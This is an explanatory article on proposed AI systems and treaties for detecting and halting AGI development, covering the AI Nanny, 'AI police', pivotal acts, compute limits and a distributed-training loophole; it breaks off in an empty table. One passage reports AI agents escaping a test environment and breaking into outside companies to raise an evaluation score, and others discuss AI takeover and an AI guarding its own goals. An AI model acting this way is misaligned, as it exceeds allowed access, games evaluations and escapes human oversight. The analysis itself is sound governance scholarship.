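# AI systems that would monitor the world to detect and stop AGI development

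## What it would mean for an AI to police AGI development

An AGI monitor is a proposed AI system, or set of systems, that would watch the world's AI chips, data centers, supply chains and research for unsanctioned attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If it found one, it would alert human authorities or, in more ambitious versions, act on its own to stop the project. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" along these lines in 2011. Treaty drafts from 2025 and 2026 include a more modest version, in which people enforce the rules and AI tools do some of the checking.

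No AI system for policing AGI development exists, and work on its parts is at an early stage. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that says the world lacks the tools to pace AI development and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. Two months later, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for serious incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel is a monitoring arrangement.

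The hardware for checking compliance with AI rules is still limited to single racks and testbeds. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such hardware, describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). It is using one rack of Nvidia chips to test whether an outsider can confirm what the chips computed. Experts disagree widely about how quickly this hardware could be scaled up. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) covers checks that are built into chips and good enough for rival states. Its estimates range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to impossible. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is closer to the optimistic end, at least for data centers, estimating a few years if governments make a serious effort.

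### Terms and units

AGI means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most of the fear is about superintelligence, but a monitor has to look for AGI, because an AI that can do whatever a human researcher does can also do AI research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wrote the most detailed treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. According to the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe they could be close to that point, so there may not be much time left to stop before it.

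Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Both are workloads, meaning jobs that a computer runs. A monitor could focus on training as long as no existing model is dangerous. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI development, Scher and colleagues think controls would have to cover inference too and be much more intrusive.

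Both processes consume compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation. Analysts measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion FLOP/s at a precision typical of AI work. Analysts compare clusters of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents.

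An authority that wants to limit the size of training runs with a compute threshold can do so largely by controlling who holds large clusters. It can leave small clusters alone because they would take years to finish a large run. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running constantly at their rated speed, sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need eight years for a run of that size, while ten thousand would need less than five days.

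### Why large projects leave traces

Compute is physical, so it is easier to monitor and restrict than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both advantages among its five arguments for building verification around compute. The compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so an authority could start counting chips at the factory.

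Thousands of chips in one place also draw a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so they need a large power supply, cooling equipment and a building. The survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ways for one country to look for such sites without another's permission, including remote sensing for visual and thermal signatures and monitoring power consumption for patterns typical of a large cluster. A secret project also has to recruit skilled researchers and keep them quiet. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier research.

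All of these traces depend on the current way of building AI, and they are fading. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a project that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 370.

### Why stopping most projects would not be enough

The case for a global AGI monitor starts from the claim that a single careless project could be catastrophic for everyone. A government that stops nine in ten violations has done well with most crimes and dangerous products, but on that view the same success rate would not be good enough for AGI. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the general principle that the more destructive a single incident would be, the harder it must be to cause one if civilization is to be safe.

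Suppose ten projects each carry an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance that at least one goes wrong is about 65 percent. Stopping eight of them lowers it to 19 percent, a large improvement but still an intolerable risk. The number of projects also wouldn't stay at two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay AGI, because weaker actors keep gaining the ability to build it unless progress in both hardware and software halts everywhere. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together but enforced nothing on others, they estimate that the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

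AI researchers are divided over the premise that AGI could be catastrophic. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, a large minority of respondents (38 percent) gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. There is now some direct evidence that a well-resourced developer can unintentionally lose control of its systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody died, and the claim that losing control of AI could end civilization rests on arguments about future systems. A reader who rejects those arguments has little reason to want a global monitor, since ordinary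 regulation that catches most offenders would be enough.

### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is an action that ends the period in which anyone could cause catastrophe by building unsafe AGI. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, defines the term more broadly as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, but warns against applying it to actions that are merely useful. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligences. Dealing one percent more slowly hardly matters, because the aces are still in the deck. A card that prevented anyone from ever drawing an ace would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better.

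Global monitoring is a candidate pivotal act because it would apply to every AGI project at once, including future ones. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes a limited AI that can "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences", even if only temporarily. Arbital lists a world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies lower down, as a borderline case. This may be because a regime run by people can lapse or miss something, and AGI development could then resume.

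Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. He uses it to gauge how much power a pivotal act takes, not as a recommendation, and he concludes that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry one out. The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that conclusion in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), but argues that a laboratory planning to impose such an act alone would frighten its rivals into racing. He would rather see many states and companies each build a part. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters for disabling any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Both questions apply to Critch's version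 as much as to a single laboratory's plan.

### The working cycle

A monitor would have to repeat the same six steps, whoever builds it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a counterpart to each step, carried out mostly by people.

1. **Define what is forbidden.** Somebody has to turn "no AGI" into rules that an inspector or a program can apply.
2. **Account for chips and sites.** The authority needs a register of AI chips and of declared facilities, the data centers it has been told of. It also has to search for undeclared ones. The draft would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a monitored facility.
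3. **Check use.** At each declared facility the monitor compares the actual workloads with the permitted ones, and above all looks for training that the operator has passed off as inference.
4. **Watch research.** Better algorithms and data can substitute for chips, so progress would continue if an agreement controlled compute alone, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. Restricted research is research that an agreement forbids because it advances AI capability or undermines verification. Methods for training one model across many scattered computers are an example of the second kind.
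5. **Decide.** A person, a council or the monitor itself weighs the evidence, allows for a false alarm and settles on a response. The draft gives policy and the approval of surprise inspections to a council of the US and China, which can take such decisions only by consensus.
6. **Intervene.** The response might begin with diplomacy and sanctions and end with physical disruption of the project.

Steps two to four make up verification, the methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping the rules.

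A hypothetical case shows how these steps depend on each other. A company in a country that has signed the agreement wants to train a forbidden model the size of DeepSeek-R1. It has 4,000 H100-equivalents running at half their rated speed, so the job takes about 23 days. If the rules count every training run separately, the company can split the job into smaller runs without breaking any rule. If the rules are sound but the chips were smuggled in and appear on no register, inspectors never visit. Even if the chips are registered, the company can describe the cluster as a chatbot service unless the check can tell training from inference. A new algorithm that needs a tenth of the compute could bring the whole job under the legal limit, unless somebody was monitoring the research that led to it. Even if all of this works and the run is detected on day five, the model will be finished and copied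 before a council that debates for three weeks reaches a decision. Deciding the same afternoon doesn't help if the host government refuses access and nobody is willing to force it to comply.

If each of the six steps worked 90 percent of the time, and all six had to work, the monitor would succeed only 53 percent of the time. This estimate is somewhat too low because the detection steps can cover for one another. For example, an employee who talks to inspectors may reveal chips missing from the register. Treating research monitoring as an independent second route to discovery raises the figure to about 72 percent. The definition, the decision and the intervention have no comparable backup. And a government that wanted to hide a project would try to defeat all the detection steps at once, so they would tend to fail together.

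The last two steps in particular get harder over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI while the world's stock of compute keeps growing. As compute grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the pause remains worth keeping for both countries through month 18.9. Some changes, such as halving the cost of monitoring, would prolong it, to month 31.8 in the most favorable case. The exact months depend on the example's assumptions, but in general a monitor that was fast enough when the agreement began may be too slow two years later.

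### Capability and autonomy

Proposals for a monitor differ in how capable and how autonomous it would be. Capability ranges from a narrow program that recognizes a training run in power readings to a superhuman general AI that could outwit a state's intelligence services. Autonomy ranges from a detection-only monitor, which reports to humans who decide what to do, to an autonomous enforcer, which can act against a project without human approval.

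The treaty drafts involve AI with limited ability and little freedom to act. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms gives AI a supporting role in which it might classify workloads or test models without leaking sensitive data. This is attractive because a program could examine a company's secrets and report only a verdict. Yudkowsky's GPU-burner is at the opposite extreme, with superhuman ability and complete freedom to use it.

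A superhuman analyst could also be confined to writing reports, or a fairly simple detector could be wired to something destructive, as in Critch's network of pulse emitters. One reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* asked how often that network would raise a false alarm, and whether a system based in the United States would fire into China or Russia if it located rogue AI there. Another suspected that any system complex enough to recognize rogue AI across the world's computers would also be complex enough to hack.

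How far a monitor has to go along the two axes depends mainly on how many governments cooperate. If governments open their data centers and handle enforcement themselves, the AI only has to read evidence, and narrow tools may be enough. If a major power refuses, someone has to overcome its resistance. If the AI has to do it, it would need the kind of power that Yudkowsky thinks no system weak enough to be safe can have.

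## Proposals for such a monitor, from the AI Nanny to the monitored treaty

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel proposed an AI with nearly all the power anyone could give one. Its purpose would be to postpone the Singularity, the point at which machines far smarter than people would transform the world faster than people could follow. The Nanny would keep the planet under control while humanity worked out what kind of Singularity it wanted. Later authors have mostly looked for ways to do this with a weaker AI or one with less freedom to act.

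### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The Nanny is a general AI that chooses the actions it calculates will best serve its explicit goals. Goertzel describes it as mildly superhuman, although he also says it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It monitors the internet and physical space through surveillance systems. It acts through a huge force of robots and connections to robot factories, self-driving cars, and home and building automation systems.

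Its builders would give it seven standing instructions:

- Leave its own goals alone.
- Avoid changing its own intelligence rapidly.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
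- Keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

None of the AI Nanny's seven instructions mentions AGI. The Nanny would stop a rival AGI project under the fifth instruction, because a rival could interfere with it. The same instruction would let it stop research on anything else it judged to be a threat, such as better ways of hiding from cameras.

Goertzel sees two ways to install a Nanny. Somebody could build one and impose it, or the most powerful governments could install one by cooperating more closely than they do today. He thinks an open, international and democratic project would be safer, because people would otherwise suspect the developers of hiding an override that made the Nanny obey only them. He guessed in 2011 that a determined effort could produce one in a couple of decades.

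The 200-year term is a placeholder. When it ends, power passes to another AI, not back to a human government. If nobody has worked out how to launch a good Singularity by then, Goertzel suggests running the Nanny for another couple of centuries. If somebody works it out after 20 years, everyone still has to wait the other 180. He considers that tolerable because the Nanny would keep people alive and comfortable.

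His argument has five premises. Halting technological progress is infeasible. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less skill and money. Humans are losing the ability to monitor it all. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity. And permanent limits on new technology are undesirable.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Goertzel defends it by arguing that the really hard problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent, and a Nanny wouldn't rewrite itself. That may prevent its goals from drifting, but it wouldn't correct goals that were wrong from the start, and an AI that protects its own goals would also protect the mistakes in them. When one critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, Goertzel replied only "Oops." He admits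 that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution.

Goertzel himself calls the idea odious, compares it to government, and asks for a less odious alternative that is still moderately realistic. A year later, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) presented the Nanny more as a possible future than as a plan. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs give up trying to create one, and Goertzel offered the Nanny as one way this could happen. He also allowed for a version that prevents the Singularity forever, which his earlier essay had ruled out as undesirable.

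### Turchin's narrow AI and "AI police"

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in 2012 that a superintelligent Nanny would raise all the usual problems of controlling a superintelligence. Alexey Turchin accepts the objection in *Narrow AI Nanny*, a manuscript from around 2018, and proposes doing the same job with narrow AI, meaning programs that are good at particular tasks such as breaking codes, recognizing faces or planning a war.

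He thinks the most likely builder is the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the US National Security Agency or its Chinese counterpart. Such an agency has money, sensors and data that companies can't match. It can also learn from others' published research while keeping its own secret.

The agency first gains an advantage large enough to overcome every rival, and it must know it has this advantage. It uses the advantage to take over the world, then sets up the "AI police", a global surveillance system that looks for unauthorized AI research as well as biological and nuclear dangers. After that it either bans advanced AI research or lets it advance slowly along a safe path. Turchin says he isn't recommending this. He calls it the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent and acknowledges that it amounts to starting a war against the whole world.

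Turchin's historical model is the machine that helped the Allies break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. It did only one thing, but it let the Allies learn German plans. The Allies could also tell that they were ahead, because an enemy with a similar machine would have switched to harder codes. A modern equivalent might locate all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or find the codes to disable them. Turchin expects any such lead to last a year at most, which would leave the agency little time to confirm it. He warns that a wrong estimate could start a world war.

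Once in place, the AI police would identify every researcher and company able to do the forbidden work and install monitoring in every capable research center. Turchin compares this to policing in New Orleans, where the police used software from the data-analysis company Palantir to pick out potential criminals from their activity on social networks. The AI police would do what intelligence agencies do now without their blind spots, though Turchin worries that one would remain at the center of the system.

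Narrow AI may be easier to control than Goertzel's Nanny, but Turchin's plan leaves enormous power with the AI's owners and sets no date for the AI police to disband. Turchin warns that the victors could set up a totalitarian world government, or that corrupt officials could use the system for private profit. He also thinks a real takeover would be more likely to serve nationalist or sectarian goals than AI safety. He would much prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, though he thinks it would also need AI police.

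The plan also needs a period in which narrow AI is powerful and AGI is still some way off. Turchin thought the world was in such a period when he wrote. If the leading companies are as close to automating AI research as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* believe, that period may be nearly over.

Turchin later placed the Nanny within a wider classification. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a solution local if it makes one AI safe and global if it ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. They sort the global solutions into four groups:

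- **No AI.** Governments ban AGI, or somebody cuts off an ingredient it needs, for instance by closing the world's 200 or so chip factories.
- **One AI.** The first powerful AI prevents anyone from creating another. The Nanny belongs here.
- **Many AIs.** A network of AIs contains any member that goes rogue, because together they are more intelligent than it is.
- **Humans within AI.** People merge with AI, or computer models of human minds run it from the inside.

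At least three of the groups include some kind of monitor. The AI police can be a single surveillance system or a network of AIs that keep each other in check. A ban also needs an enforcer, and Turchin and colleagues think a UN agency strong enough to enforce one would amount to a world government for containing AI.

They also describe four levels of Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large international project to build an AI that relies more on stored knowledge than on flexible reasoning. The third is a set of narrow AIs working as police, and the fourth is Goertzel's original Nanny. So on their account a Nanny need not be superhuman, at least if somebody has already secured worldwide authority for it. They concede that the concept doesn't explain how it would get that authority. They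 also warn that a country known to be building an AI to take over the world would give its rivals a reason to strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons, which is a serious problem for the plan in Turchin's own manuscript.

### Bostrom's preventive policing

Goertzel's second premise, that small groups can do more and more damage, is also the starting point of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest shades of gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

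Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Censorship would soon fail because other people would rediscover the method, and no government could collect all the glass and batteries. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since with some technologies a handful of them would be enough.

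Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy everything even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

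He concludes that a general defense would require two things the world lacks: preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement.

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates how far the policing might go. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. When the software detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Other software and other people watch the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring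 everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

The panopticon is an enormous detection-only monitor, because the AI sorts the evidence and human officers decide. It doesn't fit today's AGI projects well. In a footnote, Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a different kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have an incentive to take risks at everyone else's expense. He says it is less clear how domestic surveillance could help with such problems, which mainly call for global governance. Watching what every citizen does would make more sense if ordinary computers became powerful enough to train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues expect that to happen eventually if algorithms keep improving at their historical rate, which is one of their reasons for restricting research.

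Bostrom argues that a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while there might be only days or hours of warning before a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A government could therefore build the system early and leave it mostly idle, at the risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". The system would have to remain available until somebody found a way to protect against the technology, which might never happen for some technologies.

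Bostrom told Cherwell, a student newspaper at Oxford, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". That is fair, as the paper reaches no conclusion on whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. But it also leaves open who might run such a system. Under its hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would suffice, an arrangement close to the second step of Turchin's plan.

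### Treaties that states would enforce

Goertzel assumed that nobody could halt technology. The treaty designs are based on the view that governments could halt one part of it, the development of more capable AI, if enough of them feared the consequences. The fullest design is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which came out in November 2025 and appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. It gives every position of authority to people.

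The council of the United States and China sets the budget and could later admit other members. It appoints a director-general for a four-year term to run the Coalition Technical Body, which receives declarations about chips, coordinates monitoring and proposes changes to the rules. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general can change some limits immediately, but the changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. Each country also runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both.

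Member states would have 120 days to find all but the smallest clusters of AI chips and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they were, under monitoring, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Training runs above a certain size would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse.

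Under the limits on research, states would monitor "controlled" research and prevent "banned" research, and each state would need a domestic agency to explain the rules and penalize violations. A division of the technical body would decide which research belongs in each category. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

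A country that suspects another of cheating first notifies it, and the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If that doesn't settle the matter, the council can send inspectors, whom the host must admit within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. These can target countries outside the agreement as well as members. The attacker must state publicly what would make it stop and may not use the action to take territory or change a regime.

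Because the council decides only by consensus, the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. The draft compensates by relying on both countries' intelligence services and by letting any member state take a Protective Action before the council reviews it. In a dispute between the two countries, the gradual process could fail early and leave force as the main threat. That threat might deter cheating, but it could also make a false accusation very dangerous.

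The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The authors think this could take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or permanently disable its larger chip clusters. Other states could still act against it if it tried to build superintelligence. The authors acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

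AI has only a small part in the draft. Its methods for checking how chips are used include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, and repeating declared computations to see whether the results match. AI tools could help analyze some of that evidence. The closest the draft comes to automatic enforcement is a remote switch that would let the council disable chips when nobody could verify their use. The draft also mentions, without adopting it, a hardware lock that would stop a chip from working unless several countries kept renewing their approval. If those approvals lapsed, the lock could shut down a data center without anyone making a new decision, but it wouldn't assess whether the owner had cheated.

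Two related proposals also leave enforcement to governments. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes capping the compute used to train and run AI and making developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years and creating international institutions to oversee the prohibition.

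The treaty drafts do not propose an autonomous AI enforcer. The table compares the main designs by the AI's capability and autonomy, and lists who would build each one and when it would end.

| Design | Builder | Capability of the AI | Autonomy of the AI | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny (2011) | One party acting alone, or the leading governments together | Superhuman general intelligence | Autonomous enforcer, with its own robots | Hands power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
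| Narrow AI Nanny and AI police (around 2018) | Intelligence service of a nuclear superpower | Very strong at particular tasks | Serves the state that owns it; no clear rule on when it may act alone | No date |
| High-tech Panopticon (2019) | National governments, or a global authority | Recognizes suspicious behavior in video and sound | Detection-only; human officers decide | When a protective technology exists, which may be never |
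| Treaty draft (2025) | Coalition led by the United States and China | Narrow tools, alongside sensors and inspectors | Detection-only at most; states decide and enforce | When governments agree that superintelligence can be built safely |

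## Defining prohibited development precisely enough for a machine to enforce

A monitor needs a rule that separates legal computing from illegal computing. "Do not build AGI" doesn't do this, because whether a model is an AGI depends on what it can do after training, and nobody can reliably predict that beforehand. Power meters and network sensors only measure how hard the chips are working, and even the training code doesn't show how capable the model will be.

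The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft treats any developer who exceeds its numerical limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's real purpose.

The draft's definition of AI has a different fault. It may be broad enough to cover spellcheckers, as the draft acknowledges. The draft expresses reluctance to narrow the definition to machine learning, the method behind all of today's leading models, because researchers could then pursue superintelligence by another method without breaking the rule.

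### Training compute

The usual solution is to limit the total compute of a training run. A monitor can estimate this total by multiplying the speed of the chips by the share of it in use and by the running time. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities but chose compute because it can be measured in advance.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the limits from the 2025 versions of four proposals: the treaty draft, *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. "Oversight" in the table means monitoring in the treaty draft and licensing in the other two proposals that include it.

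| Proposal | Training run banned above | Oversight of training above | Cluster banned above | Oversight of clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²² FLOP | No limit | 16 H100-equivalents |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
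| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The compute limits in the strictest and loosest bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

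A compute limit wrongly forbids large models that are good at only one thing, such as driving a car. The treaty draft lets the director-general exempt such models. Someone must then judge whether a large model is narrow, which is the kind of judgment the limit was meant to avoid.

A compute limit also permits dangerous models that needed little new training. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it a little more for a new purpose. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, 1 percent would be 4 × 10²² FLOP. The treaty draft allows more than twice that for further training of existing models, although inspectors would have to approve the training.

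A compute limit also depends on how operations are counted. Chips can do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The draft counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so that a developer can't halve the official size of a run by switching formats. But its definitions leave open whether several rounds of further training on one model are counted together. If they aren't, a developer could give an old model 10²⁴ FLOP of new training in ten rounds of 10²³ FLOP without breaking the limit. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by counting cumulative compute. As *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its total passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which triggers extra duties but no ban.

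### Cluster size

A limit on clusters restricts how quickly anyone could break the limit on training. It applies before a run starts, and a monitor can check it by counting chips if it has their locations.

The treaty draft's line of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to a rated speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that speed. They would then reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins, in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. On either calculation, someone with an unregistered cluster could take less than three weeks to secretly complete a run that should have been monitored, but a banned run would take years.

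This limit covers many computers that have nothing to do with AGI. The draft's examples of clusters above the limit include every supercomputer. Their owners would face monitoring, not a ban, but their number would grow as chips became cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks AI development, shows performance per dollar improving by 49 percent a year. At that rate, the computing speed that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $68,000 five years later, which many small businesses could afford. By comparison, the largest known data center has the computing speed of 1.5 million H100s, about 94,000 times the limit.

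### The repair of the "covered chip cluster"

The draft calls a cluster that owners must register a "covered chip cluster". In the original wording of November 2025, this meant any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a combined computing capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips counted as networked if they met any one of three conditions:

- They were in the same physical location.
- The total bandwidth between the machines exceeded 25 gigabits per second.
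- They were "networked to perform workloads together".

The threshold is 25 gigabits per second because that is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. Developers normally need much faster links to train a model, so chips joined only by ordinary internet connections seemed harmless.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) described how an evader could exploit a gap by scattering thousands of chips across small sites, each below the limit. Each site would train on its own share of the data, and the sites would combine their results over the internet. The third condition already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one site would see a legal number of chips on an ordinary connection, and the owner could deny any link to the others.

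The report reviews the literature on distributed training and presents a simulator built to predict how well it would work at scales nobody has yet tried. MIRI then added a memory limit, so a cluster now also counts as covered if its AI chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s at 80 GB each.

The old definition limited only speed, so an evader could choose slower chips with plenty of memory. For example, it allowed 48 chips at one site if each had a third of an H100's speed and the same 80 GB of memory, for a total of 3,840 GB. The new definition allows only 16 of these chips. With less memory at each site, the evader has to spread the model over more sites and send more data over slow connections. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites.

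By MIRI's own estimates, a state that could afford twice the cost and run tens of thousands of sites could still use the loophole MIRI describes as closed, by keeping every site within the numerical limits. MIRI relies on chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections to expose such a network.

Evaders can also design around each number in the definition. They can stay under the bandwidth limit by using slower networks and under the speed limit by building smaller sites, and the lack of a memory limit favored chips with a lot of memory. The draft tries to prevent this with broader language, for example by forbidding owners to split up clusters to evade registration or to rotate chips among sites "to defeat monitoring". Those clauses are harder to design around, but they depend on the owner's purpose, which no sensor can measure.

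### How fast the limits lose their meaning

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for numerical limits, a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But 10²⁴ FLOP of training produces a more capable model every year, while a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive now as it was in 1974.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed falls vary widely, and the treaty draft's figure of threefold a year is only one of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) lists several low estimates, including a halving every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) uses recent estimates of a halving every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year,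 with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, but its 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights, and the median of the same data is 16-fold.

The table shows what would happen to a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years at four of these rates. The last column gives the time that 16 H100s at 40 percent utilization would then need to match what a 10²⁴ FLOP run could achieve two years earlier, when the same chips would have needed five years.

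| Yearly fall in compute needed | A legal run after two years is worth | Limit needed to hold capability steady | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
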